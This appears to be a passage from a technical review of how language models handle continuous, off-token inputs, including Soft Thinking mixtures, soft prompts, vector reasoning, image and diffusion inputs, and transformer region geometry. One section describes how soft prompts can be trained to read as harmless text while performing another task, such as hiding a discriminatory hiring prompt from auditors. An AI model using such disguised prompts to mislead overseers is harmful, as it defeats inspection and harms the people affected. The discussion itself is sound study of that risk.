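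Backour shows that mixtures would be unstable under such feedback even in a network that blended its hidden states perfectly. Suppose that the mixture has weight $w$ on token A and $1-w$ on token B, and that only these two can come next. Let $L$, the *coupling*, measure how strongly each token favours itself as its own successor. If A makes A more likely next, B makes B more likely by the same factor, and there is no overall preference for either, then after A the odds of A over B are $e^L$ to 1, and after B they are 1 to $e^L$. The scores mix linearly, the softmax turns them into probabilities, and the next weight is

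$$w' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L(2w-1)}}.$$

An even mixture stays even, but each step multiplies a slightly uneven mixture's deviation from one half by about $L/2$, so the deviation grows when $L > 2$. At $L = 2$, each token's own successor has a probability of 88%.

For $L = 4$, a mixture that starts at 55% goes to 60%, 69%, 82%, 93% and 97%, and settles near 98%. Below the threshold, mixtures move toward 50/50 instead. For $L = 1$, the weight goes from 55% to 52.5% and then 51.2%. A 70/30 mixture and a 30/70 mixture both approach 50/50, so the model loses the information about which token had more weight.

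To measure the coupling in real models, Backour ran Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B for 50 steps on each of the two pure tokens and mixed only the final scores. The coupling stayed mostly above 2, and mixtures that started just above or below one half quickly moved to opposite ends. Dividing the coupling by increasing factors made the two paths merge, with the change at a coupling of about 2. This last test is not fully independent of the formula, because Backour applied the formula to the measured couplings. It shows that the threshold holds when the coupling varies from step to step, but not that a model running on its own mixtures would behave this way.

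With more than two tokens, a correction that keeps the proportions fixed would have to change with the context. Backour proves that for $K$ tokens it may need at least $K-1$ separate pieces of information about the context. The proof assumes that the context can shift the proportions in every direction, an assumption the experiments do not test.

### Replacing a mixture by its strongest token

If one token dominates, replacing the whole mixture with that token should change little. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, using the reasoning model QwQ-32B as it worked through competition mathematics with Soft Thinking. At each of nearly a million steps, they compared the model's next-token probabilities after the full mixture with its probabilities after only the most likely token, and after only the second most likely. Using the most likely token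 usually made almost no difference, while using the second most likely often made close to the largest difference possible.

This result might only reflect the weights, since most mixtures in ordinary use are heavily weighted towards one token. Wu and colleagues therefore also picked steps where the two leading tokens led to very different continuations, and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the hidden states of earlier layers to see which tokens score highest there. Continuations of both tokens appeared in the first two or three layers. In later layers, the first token's continuations dominated and the second's faded.

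With Soft Thinking, the token with the largest weight in one mixture largely determines the next mixture, so the model's reasoning stays close to what it would write if it always chose the most likely token. Wu and colleagues tested three reasoning models on eight benchmarks. Soft Thinking averaged 72 to 80, below the 79 to 83 from ordinary random sampling of tokens. When they added random noise to the weights, so that a different token could have the largest weight, the averages rose to between 80 and 83, slightly above ordinary sampling for each model.

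In April 2026, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach tested a similar replacement in *The Illusion of Superposition?*. Every 50 steps of Soft Thinking, they replaced the current mixture with its top token and left everything before it unchanged. The hidden states hardly changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 for QwQ-32B and 0.998 for the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B.

The mixtures were almost pure, though. Their average entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread, was 0.18 nats for QwQ-32B and 0.10 for Qwen2-1.5B. Two-token mixtures with those entropies have weights of about 95.5% to 4.5% and 98% to 2%, respectively. Replacing such a mixture with its main token changes the input only slightly, so the high similarity is weak evidence of how the network would process an even mixture.

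Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore repeated the test with equal weights on the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens. In the middle layers, the hidden states were again close to those of the token that the model had rated most likely. Since the weights were equal, the earlier text must have helped determine which token the hidden states resembled, so the order of the weights cannot be the whole explanation.

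The models also performed better on these inputs than one might expect. When QwQ-32B's reasoning consisted of equal mixtures of three tokens, it solved 94.0% of the problems in MATH500, a set of mathematics questions, compared with 97.1% for ordinary tokens, though it needed about a quarter more steps.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also fed equal mixtures of random tokens to Pythia-1B and found that the predictions became concentrated on a few tokens in the last layers. With random weights the predictions stayed spread out, and they gradually narrowed during training, so the researchers attribute the collapse of mixtures to pretraining. But a network with random weights also makes nearly uniform predictions for ordinary tokens, and training narrows those too. Narrow predictions after a mixture also don't show that the network chose one of the mixed tokens. Backour's comparison avoids this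 problem because it measures where the mixture's hidden state lies between those of the two words.

### Whether the smooth and stepwise results conflict

The same curve can fit both the smooth transitions that Marro and colleagues describe and the near-steps that Backour describes. Because a transformer is continuous, any sudden change on the line between two tokens has to be a steep slope. If the recovered weight followed a logistic curve with the average steepness that Marro and colleagues measured, 6.2, its CALIB score would be about 0.22, close to the 0.249 of Qwen3.5-9B. The comparison is loose because one figure describes output probabilities and the other hidden states, but it doesn't suggest that the two groups of models behave in opposite ways.

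The answer "green" is harder to reconcile with collapse. If the strongest token always determined the answer, it would be red until about halfway and yellow after that.

One explanation is that the network mixes the scores in exact proportion, as in Backour's analysis of feedback. This requires neither collapse nor a new fruit. Each probability for an even mixture would then be proportional to the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of its values for the two words. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

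| Colour | "Apples" | "Bananas" | Ordinary average | Even mixture of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 70% | 2% | 36% | 23% |
| Yellow | 2% | 70% | 36% | 23% |
| Green | 28% | 28% | 28% | 54% |

Green is a reasonable second for both fruits, since many apples and all unripe bananas are green. A geometric mean is low for any answer that either word makes unlikely, so green comes first in the middle. On this account, the model is blending what it has learned about apples and bananas, and we don't have to assume it has a concept of an intermediate fruit. This would also explain why some probabilities fell outside the range between their values at the two ends.

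This explanation requires much of the information about both words to reach the final layer, and Backour's largest models seem to prevent that. The two sets of results can still both be right. "Apples" and "bananas" are similar words that share a plausible answer, while Backour's pairs have opposite answers, and Wu and colleagues deliberately chose tokens with very different continuations. The models that answered "green" are also older and have at most 9 billion parameters, and in Backour's table, small models preserve mixtures better.

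The measurements may also miss answers of this kind. The recovered weight does not reflect sideways movement, and a hidden state that leads to "green" could well lie to the side of the line between "red" and "yellow". Asking Backour's models the colour question and recording every answer would show whether a third answer is ever the most likely. The 325 three-colour mixtures are close to this test, but blood, grass and sky have no obvious second colour in common.

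### What these results imply about text

On the lines tested here, the outputs of pretrained models mostly stay nearly flat close to each token and change steeply somewhere in between, usually once. (Interpolating between hidden states inside a network produces similar plateaus.) This pattern differs from both the toy network $f$, which has a single slope between two tokens, and $g$, which has a hidden peak. It is also much less erratic than the mathematics allows. However, sampling a line at 10 or 40 steps could miss a peak narrower than the gap between steps, and the lines cover very little of embedding space.

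A linear change of coordinates can alter distances but not the proportions of a mixture. The result "green at the midpoint" therefore does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but the scale on which mwatkins arranged GPT-J's definitions can depend on it.

The result still describes only one particular extension of the model. No prompt contains the midpoint between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". A question about "apples and bananas" uses three separate tokens, and the model can attend to each of them. If the answer to "Are they red?" changes 45% of the way from "apples" to "bananas" in one model and 55% of the way in another, the two models may still answer every written question identically. We can learn that the answer changes somewhere by asking about each fruit in an ordinary prompt and seeing that the answers differ.

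The shape of the curve matters for text in one way, which is that it affects HotFlip and other methods that rely on the gradient at a token. If the hidden state hardly changes at the start of the line between two tokens, the gradient along that line is small, so these methods will predict that replacing the first token with the second has little effect, even when the replacement reverses the model's answer. Backour's results suggest that this error should be larger in bigger models.

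## Models built or trained to accept continuous inputs

In most of those experiments, the model received off-token vectors only because an experimenter inserted them. Other systems receive such vectors in normal use. An engineer may have tuned the vectors for a task, the model may feed them back to itself, or they may come from an image. For these systems, a region of embedding space that contains no token embeddings can still contain real inputs.

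### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that a model receives along with the embeddings of the user's text. To make one for sorting film reviews, for example, an engineer freezes the model's weights and adjusts the vectors by gradient descent until the model sorts the reviews correctly. The vectors don't have to match the embeddings of any tokens. The system then adds the same soft prompt to every review, so every input to the model contains off-token vectors.

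A common way to interpret a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with it. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested how far one can trust the resulting text. They hypothesized that for any task and any text, even text that is irrelevant to the task or contradicts it, there is a soft prompt of the same length as the text that this method converts to that text and that solves the task almost as well as the best one.

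To find such prompts, they minimised

$$\ell(p) + \frac{\gamma}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert p_i - e_i\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the error on the task, $L$ is the number of tokens in the target text, $p_i$ is the $i$-th vector of the soft prompt, and $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token of the target text. The constant $\gamma$, usually 0.01, sets how strongly the penalty pulls the vectors towards the text. The model was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. There were 62 target texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. The table compares the results with those of soft prompts trained without the penalty.

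| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Word overlap with target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94% generally means one word is wrong. One news-sorting prompt matched, word for word, an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, but still sorted 89.2% of the articles correctly. Prompts trained to read as an accurate description of their task lost about as much accuracy as those that read as irrelevant text.

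The method worked poorly for texts of only four tokens, where the overlap fell below 60%. The disguise caused a smaller relative loss in larger models, 0.2% for the largest GPT-2 compared with 1.2% for the smallest. All of these models are tiny by current standards, but the trend gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger ones.

When continuous vectors are read as tokens, a whole region of vectors is read as the same token. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). Every vector whose first coordinate exceeds its second is read as A, including (1, 0.9) and (5, −7), but a network can respond to those two vectors in completely different ways. In GPT-2, a 14-token prompt has 17,920 adjustable coordinates, which leaves plenty of room to solve a task without changing the tokens the vectors are read as.

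This is compatible with the finding that a model's output barely changes close to each token. That finding was measured along straight lines towards other tokens, whereas gradient descent searches all directions for those that affect the output most. The region that is read as A also extends infinitely far, so a vector can be read as A without being close to it.

A list of nearest tokens is therefore weak evidence of what a vector does. It can still be useful, since the few wrong words sometimes suited the task, such as "terrible" in two prompts for rating film reviews. But someone who wants to hide a prompt's purpose can train such words away. Khashabi and colleagues describe a company that ranks job applicants with a soft prompt that discriminates against a minority, and reassures its customers by showing them the harmless text the prompt projects to. Testing the system on many applications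 would give better evidence than reading that text.

### Reasoning in vectors

A soft prompt stays fixed once it is made, but a model that reasons with continuous states produces a new vector at every step and receives it as the next input. The vector can be a mixture of token embeddings, as in Soft Thinking, or the last hidden state, as in Coconut (Hao et al., 2024). Coconut doesn't convert the hidden state into token probabilities and back into an embedding, so its inputs aren't restricted to such mixtures.

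In theory, reasoning in vectors can take far fewer steps. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) cites a result about deciding whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. With $n$ points, a two-layer transformer needs a number of steps proportional to $n$ if it reasons in vectors, and to $n^2$ if it reasons in ordinary tokens. A vector can represent all the points reached so far, so the model doesn't have to follow one route at a time, as it does in a written chain of reasoning.

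Ordinary pretrained models mostly lose this advantage because mixtures collapse towards one token as the model processes them. Training might fix that, but it is difficult. For example, Coconut's training imitates written solutions and computes gradients through the whole chain of vectors, which limited it to six continuous steps.

Butt and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead, so the model learns from whether its final answers are right. This requires some variation between attempts, and a mixture computed from the probabilities is the same every time. They therefore add random noise to each input:

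$$\tilde h_t = \sum_v p_{t-1}(v)\,e_v + \sigma\varepsilon_t ,$$

where $p_{t-1}(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ and each coordinate of $\varepsilon_t$ comes from a standard normal distribution. If a noisy vector led to a right answer, training changes the model so that its noiseless mixture moves closer to that vector. This adds almost no computation, and the models could train on chains of hundreds of vectors.

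The noise is about a third as long as a typical token embedding. One version of the method adds it to a true mixture of embeddings, and another adds it to what is practically a single token's embedding. The table below gives the percentage of mathematics questions solved in one attempt (pass@1) and in at least one of 32 attempts (pass@32). Each model trained on questions from the benchmark named, and all reasoned in ordinary tokens during the test.

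| Model and benchmark | Measure | Before training | Trained on ordinary tokens | Trained on noisy tokens | Trained on noisy mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | pass@1 | 71.4 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 77.2 |
| | pass@32 | 96.8 | 94.1 | 97.4 | 97.9 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | pass@1 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 48.5 | 44.5 |
| | pass@32 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | pass@1 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 83.7 | 82.6 |
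| | pass@32 | 98.5 | 95.1 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | pass@1 | 29.0 | 59.0 | 58.1 | 54.7 |
| | pass@32 | 81.0 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 84.4 |

Butt and colleagues describe the pass@1 results as broadly comparable. That description is more accurate for noisy tokens than for noisy mixtures, which score more than four points below ordinary tokens on MATH. On pass@32, both kinds of noisy training beat ordinary training in every row, but they leave the Llama models within about a point of their scores before training. Training on vectors seems to help mainly by preserving a variety of solutions that ordinary training destroys. It also prevented serious damage in one case, when Llama 8B was trained on GSM8K. The model's pass@1 on MATH fell from 44.4% to 20.2% with ordinary tokens but stayed near 44.6% with either kind of noise.

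All of the trained models, including those trained on thousands of off-token vectors, generally did best when they reasoned in ordinary tokens. The Llama 3B model trained on GSM8K with noisy mixtures solved 77.2% of the questions in one attempt with tokens and 74.5% with noiseless mixtures. Over 32 attempts, it solved 97.9% with tokens and 94.2% with noisy mixtures.

The noise results also show again that a vector's nearest token reveals little about how the vector affects the model. Llama 3B's embeddings have 3,072 coordinates, and random noise spreads evenly over all of them. If a typical embedding has length $r$, noise of length $r/3$ moves the vector by only about $0.006r$ in the direction of any particular other token, so the nearest token almost never changes. Noise of length $3r$ would rarely change it either, but with that much noise, pass@1 on GSM8K fell to 65.4%, below the untrained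 model's 71.4%. Because of normalisation, the effect depends mainly on the vector's direction, which noise of length $r/3$ turns by about 18 degrees and noise of length $3r$ by about 72.

### Whether the convex hull is familiar territory

Models can process mixtures of token embeddings without special training, and a popular explanation is that every mixture lies in the convex hull of those embeddings. In an appendix, *SofT-GRPO* takes this explanation from the original work on Soft Thinking and describes the hull as a well-confined space. But it adds that not all points in the hull are equally interpretable or accessible to the model, and that mixtures with evenly spread weights are the problem.

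This follows from the approximation behind Soft Thinking. Suppose that a model gives each of two next tokens a probability of 50%, and would then reach the right answer 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other. Its overall chance is 50%. Soft Thinking replaces this average over two runs with a single run on the average of the two embeddings:

$$\sum_v p(v)\,P(\text{answer}\mid v) \;\approx\; P\Bigl(\text{answer}\,\Big|\,\sum_v p(v)\,e_v\Bigr).$$

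The two sides are equal if the probability of the answer changes linearly between the embeddings, and nearly equal if one token has almost all the weight. For an even mixture in a nonlinear network, the right-hand side could have almost any value. At the midpoint between the two tokens, the toy network $f$ outputs their average, 0.5, as the equation requires, but $g$ outputs 2.5.

The hull also contains points far from every token. If ten embeddings of length $r$ are perpendicular to each other, their even mixture is about $0.95r$ from each. The noise that Butt and colleagues add moves a token only about $0.33r$ in a random direction, but the resulting vector almost certainly lies outside the hull. None of Llama 3B's roughly 128,000 token embeddings should extend further than about $0.1r$ in that direction if their lengths are similar, and no mixture can extend further than the tokens do.

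Training thus worked with inputs outside the hull, but it has also failed with inputs inside it. *SofT-GRPO* trains models on mixtures too, but it randomizes the mixture weights, so every input stays inside the hull. It adds Gumbel noise to the tokens' log probabilities, divides by a temperature and applies the softmax. If the two highest noisy log probabilities differ by 0.5, the leading token gets 99.3% of the pair's combined weight at a temperature of 0.1, but only 88% at 0.25. Training succeeded at 0.1 and collapsed at 0.25. It also collapsed when the mixtures could include very unlikely tokens.

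*SofT-GRPO* attributes the collapse to inputs outside the embedding space the model was pretrained on. If this is right, that space must be much smaller than the hull, because every input in those runs was inside the hull. The two sets of experiments use different training methods and some different models, so they don't isolate the effect of position, but they suggest that being close to a token matters more than being inside the hull.

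Averaged over three models and five mathematics benchmarks, the successful runs beat ordinary reinforcement learning by only 0.13 points in single attempts (pass@1) and by 2.19 points on pass@32. *SofT-GRPO* also reports better scores than Butt and colleagues, such as 47.2% against 41.3% on MATH, but its tests allowed far longer chains of reasoning.

### Keeping mixtures close to tokens

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoTS*, build closeness to tokens into the method. At each step, the model samples an ordinary token $y$, and its next input is

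$$x = (1-\alpha)\,e_y + \alpha s, \qquad \alpha = \frac{p_2}{p_1+p_2},$$

where $s$ is a mixture of the most likely tokens and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest probabilities. With probabilities of 60% and 20%, $\alpha$ is 0.25. It can never exceed one half, so the sampled token always keeps at least half of the weight. The method needs no training, and the model returns to ordinary tokens for its final answer.

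In Qwen3.5-9B, $\alpha$ averaged only 0.042, so a typical input was about 96% one token. The model averaged 81.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 76.3% for ordinary sampling and 78.0% for Soft Thinking. A variant that let $\alpha$ rise to 1 scored 78.5%. These differences are less reliable than they look, because each benchmark counts equally in the average and three are mathematics competitions with 30 questions each. Nearly all of the lead over ordinary sampling comes from nine more correct answers out of those 90. Yu and colleagues tested four random seeds on the same competitions with a different model, and the seed used for the main results scored highest.

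Mixtures can also end up near tokens without such a rule. In *Stream of Belief* (Yao, Dong and Du, 2026), four copies of a model work on a question together and exchange blocks of mixtures instead of text. In each round, every copy rewrites its block after receiving the others. With Qwen3-8B on a set of logic puzzles, the average cosine similarity between a mixture and its nearest token embedding rose from 0.98 (about 11 degrees) at the start to 0.9997 (about 1.4 degrees) after 16 rounds.

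Yao and colleagues also compared collections of inputs using energy distance, which is zero when two collections have the same distribution and grows as they separate. Their mixtures were much closer to the embeddings of ordinary reasoning text than were the inputs of other methods, including methods that pass on hidden states or learned vectors. They call the drift towards tokens spontaneous alignment. One would also expect this drift from the feedback that makes mixtures unstable. As the mixtures drift, the model uses less and less of the space they make available.

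### Images in token slots

Image-and-text models are the clearest case of models that take off-token inputs, because they receive them whenever a user uploads a picture. In a common design, an image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each. A small network called the projector then converts each vector to one with as many coordinates as a token embedding. These vectors join the text in the input sequence, each filling one position. A 336-by-336-pixel picture cut into patches 14 pixels wide fills 576 positions.

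The reason rounding is mostly harmless for image classifiers also applies to the image part of the input, but not to the words next to it. Making one pixel slightly brighter moves the vectors slightly, and the new vectors also come from a valid picture. Anyone with the weights can therefore compute the gradient of the model's answer with respect to the pixels and use it to change them slightly.

However, pictures reach only a small part of embedding space. The example picture has 338,688 brightness values, while its 576 vectors have 2,359,296 coordinates in total if each has 4,096. A smooth encoder can't raise the dimension of its input, so the vectors it produces from all possible pictures form a set with at most about a seventh as many dimensions as the space around it. Most of those pictures are random static that no one would upload. A small step in an arbitrary direction from a picture's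 vectors will almost always leave the set.

These vectors also do not have to be near token embeddings. Training typically rewards the model for producing the right text about a picture, which it can do wherever the projector puts the vectors. Labelling a patch with its nearest token therefore has the same problem as reading a soft prompt that way. A better test is to change the patch in the picture and see what the model then writes.

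### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models write text by gradually cleaning up a corrupted sequence. Many of them corrupt text by replacing tokens with a mask, a special token for a blank. The model fills in the blanks it is most confident about and tries the rest again in the next step. These inputs are still tokens, but *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* changes this by keeping the model's uncertain guesses. A blank that remains enters the next step as

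$$(1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{mask}} + \alpha\sum_v p(v)\,e_v ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the entropy of the guess divided by its largest possible value. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, an even split between two tokens gives an $\alpha$ of 0.06, and an even split among 100 gives 0.43. Most inputs therefore stay close to the mask unless the model is very unsure.

The model must be trained to use these vectors. During training, they come from the predictions of a separate frozen model, because computing gradients through the whole chain of the trained model's own predictions would take too much memory. In use, the model receives its own predictions, which can be more or less confident than those it was trained on, so a temperature setting brings their confidence back into the training range. About 300 million tokens of training were enough to convert an existing model, and accuracy rose by 4 to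 11 points on various benchmarks.

Other diffusion models add random noise directly to the embeddings and learn to recover the originals at many noise levels. To generate text, they start from pure noise, reduce it step by step, and finally convert each vector to a token. Almost all of their inputs are off-token vectors, and the models are trained on such vectors.

This largely removes the freedom to choose between functions such as $f$ and $g$. Suppose that tokens A and B, at 0 and 1 on a line, are equally common, and that training adds normal noise with standard deviation $s$. If the model has to guess the original position with the smallest average squared error, the best possible answer at a noisy point $x$ is

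$$D(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-2x)/(2s^2)}} .$$

Any other continuous function does worse in training, so the data now determine $D(x)$ between the tokens as well as at them. But $D(x)$ also depends on the noise level $s$. At $x = 0.75$, it is 0.73 when $s$ is 0.5 and almost exactly 1 when $s$ is 0.1. The choice of noise levels therefore partly determines the geometry, and two sensible choices give different slopes between the same two tokens.

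The training examples also fill only a small part of the space. At any one noise level, nearly all of them lie in thin shells around the tokens, as random points in many dimensions lie in a shell around their mean. With 768 coordinates, the shells have a radius of about $27.7s$, and in practice training would never include a vector much closer to its token than that.

### Which vectors count as inputs

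A vector can count as a real input because the system can receive it or because the model was trained on vectors like it, and either can be true without the other. Soft Thinking gives an ordinary pretrained model mixtures of token embeddings that it wasn't trained on. Butt and colleagues trained models on noisy vectors, but those models work best on tokens, so they may never receive an off-token vector in use. If a commercial model accepts only text and pictures, outsiders can't submit a soft prompt, but the company that runs the model can add one to every request.

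Anyone who measures a region of embedding space therefore has to specify who or what can supply vectors there, and whether training would lead the model to respond sensibly to them. For image inputs, one can measure distances along the set of vectors that images produce. For a soft prompt, only one point may be in use, and the points around it matter only to someone who intends to retune the prompt. Normal use doesn't reach the whole space in any of these systems, so a claim about every vector within some radius will still include many that the model never receives.

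## Dividing a transformer's internal spaces into regions

Hidden states are lists of real numbers, so we can divide the space of possible hidden states into regions, as we can with embedding space. A text-only model reaches only the finitely many states that its token sequences produce, and a given region may contain many of these or none. A real transformer has no linear regions, which are regions where the network computes a single affine function. These would be the natural choice. Without them, every method in this area simplifies the model, studies one component of it, or uses regions that are only approximate.

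### Why a transformer has no exact linear regions

An affine function sends the midpoint of two inputs to the midpoint of their outputs. Attention, normalisation and the usual activation functions all lack this property.

At each position, an attention head computes a query $q$ from the current vector and a key $k_s$ from the vector $x_s$ at every position $s$ it can see. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, its output is

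$$\sum_s a_s V x_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_s}}{\sum_r e^{q\cdot k_r}},$$

where $V$ is a matrix of weights. Both $a_s$ and $Vx_s$ depend on the input, so the head multiplies one function of the input by another. Take two positions with the one-dimensional vectors 0 and $x$, and let all the weights be 1. The output at the second position is then $x\,e^{x^2}/(1+e^{x^2})$, which is 0, 0.73 and 1.96 for $x$ = 0, 1 and 2. Its graph has no straight stretch anywhere.

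If we replace the softmax with a rule that attends only to the highest-scoring position $s$, the output is $Vx_s$, which is linear in the input as long as $s$ stays the same. But Su and Liu (2026) point out in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* that the comparisons between scores are generally quadratic, because the queries and keys both depend on the input. The regions in the space of whole sequences would therefore have curved borders.

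RMSNorm bends straight lines into arcs. It sends (1, 0) to (1.41, 0), (0, 1) to (0, 1.41), and their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1). An affine function that sent the two endpoints to the same places would send the midpoint to about (0.71, 0.71).

The feed-forward layers have linear regions only if their activation function is piecewise linear, like ReLU. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. GELU is 2.996 at 3 and −0.004 at −3, so it is close to ReLU far from zero, but it curves smoothly in between. The Llama models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two functions of the input, so replacing its smooth part with ReLU would still leave quadratic pieces.

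The substitutes for linear regions divide different spaces, and what they hold fixed differs too:

| Regions | Space divided | Held fixed | Exact for the real model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytopes | Inputs to a feed-forward layer | The rest of the network | Only with activations like ReLU |
| Attention cells | One head's queries | The keys | Yes for the winning key, no for the output |
| Output cells | Final hidden states | The output weights | Yes |
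| Stable regions | Hidden states after the first layer, at the last position | The earlier positions | Approximate by definition |
| Regions for the next $n$ tokens | Sequences of $m$ input vectors | The model's weights and its decoding rule | Yes, up to rounding |

### Polytopes in the feed-forward layers

Researchers mostly explained networks in terms of single neurons or directions in the space of hidden states, both of which often respond to several unrelated things, when Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed regions as an alternative unit in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. Each ReLU neuron in a layer divides the layer's input space along a flat boundary and is active on one side and inactive on the other. Together, the boundaries cut the space into flat-sided shapes called polytopes. The same neurons are active throughout a polytope, and its spline code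 records which ones as a list of ones and zeros. Two polytopes that share a side have codes that differ in one entry, so the layer usually computes similar functions on them.

To test the idea on text, Black and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on a random sample of the Pile, a large text collection, and clustered the tokens by their activations or by their spline codes. Many of the clusters made sense to a reader. One contained decimal points in numbers, another contained references to figures and tables, and a third contained spans of time. In early layers, "http" and "https" were in one cluster, and a cluster in a later layer contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

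Every point in these clusters came from a real text, so text reaches the places they occupy. But the clusters may not have much to do with polytopes, because GPT-2's neurons have no flat on/off boundary. Many of the codes also covered several layers with attention between them, so the same vector could have different codes in different texts. The clusters show that related pieces of text activate similar sets of neurons. Black and colleagues used a standard technique to extract directions from the same activations, and these too had largely consistent meanings. They were unsure whether the polytope view was worth its extra complexity.

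For smooth activations, one version of the theory makes each entry of the code a probability instead of a zero or a one. GELU fits this description exactly, because it is a weighted average of ReLU's two pieces, $x$ and 0. The weights change continuously with $x$, so there are no longer boundaries between regions.

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), a single-author preprint, used the neurons of GPT-2 small to predict which tokens a feed-forward layer processes in a substantially nonlinear way. The predictions were about as accurate when each neuron was reduced to on or off (79.2%) as when its full value was used (78.8%). On/off values were worse at predicting the size of the layer's correction, explaining 22% of the variance compared with 36% for full values. Polytopes, which treat each neuron as a switch, are therefore a fair approximation for some purposes, at least in this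 small model and on the Wikipedia text that Balogh used.

Cosentino and Shekkizhar count regions only in the feed-forward block. They argue that the number of regions the block can use grows with the dimension of the set of its input vectors, and that this dimension grows when positions attend to more of one another. The argument does not require attention itself to be piecewise linear.

The number of available regions is enormous. A layer with $n$ ReLU neurons and $d$ inputs has at most

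$$\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$$

regions, which is 7 for three neurons in the plane. With the 3,072 neurons and 768 inputs of a feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small, the limit is more than $10^{748}$. Running the model on ten trillion tokens would visit at most $10^{13}$ of them. The number of possible texts also limits how many regions can be in use. At any position up to the 159th, fewer than $10^{748}$ different token sequences can precede and include the current token, so if the layer came near its limit, most regions would contain no text at those positions. At later positions, counting alone cannot settle the question. Some regions are definitely empty, because normalisation places every vector that enters the layer on the surface of one particular ellipsoid, and a region that misses this surface can't contain any text. A region that does meet the surface might still be empty, and the only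 proof that it isn't is a text whose vector lands there.

### One attention head with its keys fixed

Attention becomes much simpler if we hold the keys fixed and vary only the query. The scores $q\cdot k_s$ are then linear in $q$, and the set of queries for which a given key scores highest has flat sides. Su and Liu show that these sets form a power diagram. A power diagram starts from a list of centres $c_j$, each with a weight $w_j$, and assigns every point $z$ to the centre with the smallest value of

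$$\lVert z - c_j\rVert^2 - w_j .$$

If all the weights are equal, every point goes to its nearest centre. A larger weight enlarges a centre's cell at the expense of the others, and a centre with too small a weight may have no cell at all. For attention, the centres are the keys and the weights are their squared lengths, since

$$\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2 - \lVert k_j\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2 - 2\,q\cdot k_j,$$

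and the first term on the right is the same for every key.

The softmax never changes which key has the highest score, so these borders are exact for ordinary attention. In the limit where the top key receives all the attention, the head's output is constant within each cell and jumps at the borders. Ordinary attention also mixes in values from the other positions, and Su and Liu bound the resulting error. If there are $N$ keys and the top key's score exceeds every other key's score by at least $\delta$, the output differs from the top key's value by at most $(N-1)e^{-\delta}$ times the largest distance between that value and any other. With 1,024 keys, this factor is 0.046 for a lead of 10 and 6.9 for a lead of 5. A factor above 1 gives no information, because a weighted average of the values can't be further from the top key's value than the furthest value is. The bound therefore only helps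 for heads that concentrate very strongly on one position.

Several heads divide the space more finely, because each region then corresponds to a combination of winners. For a simplified transformer with $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, Su and Liu prove that the largest possible number of linear regions grows with the number of keys as

$$N^{\min(H,\,d-1)\,L},$$

where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. For GPT-2 small's 12 heads and 12 layers, the exponent would be 144. The simplified transformer has hard attention, ReLU activations and no normalisation, and only one position's vector varies while the context stays fixed. The formula describes the best possible choice of weights, so it does not show how many regions a trained model has.

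The assumption of fixed keys nearly holds for text. Positions in a GPT-style model don't attend to later ones, so changing the last token changes only the last position's key in each layer. GPT-2 has only 50,257 possible last tokens for a given context. At 1,000 prompts per second, we could run all of them in under a minute and list which positions ever receive the most attention at a given head. If a position is not on the list, no last token produces a query in its cell for that context, however large the cell is in query space.

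### Cells at the output layer

At the end of the network, a model computes a score $W_j\cdot z + b_j$ for each token $j$, where $z$ is the final hidden state after normalisation, $W_j$ is the token's output vector and $b_j$ is a constant that most current models set to zero. Ma and Wolfinger prove that the top-scoring tokens divide this space into a power diagram, which they call a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram, with centres $W_j/2$ and weights $b_j + \lVert W_j\rVert^2/4$. The proof only requires expanding the square:

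$$\left\lVert z-\tfrac12 W_j\right\rVert^2 - \left(b_j+\tfrac14\lVert W_j\rVert^2\right) = \lVert z\rVert^2 - \left(W_j\cdot z + b_j\right).$$

Since $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is the same for every token, the token with the smallest value on the left has the highest score. This result is exact and holds for any model with a linear output layer.

Suppose $z$ has two coordinates, the vocabulary has three tokens, and all the constants $b_j$ are zero. The last two columns of the table are for the hidden state $z = (1, 0.5)$.

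| Token | $W_j$ | Centre | Weight | Score | Squared distance minus weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | −2.75 |
| B | (0, 4) | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 | −0.75 |
| C | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.25 |

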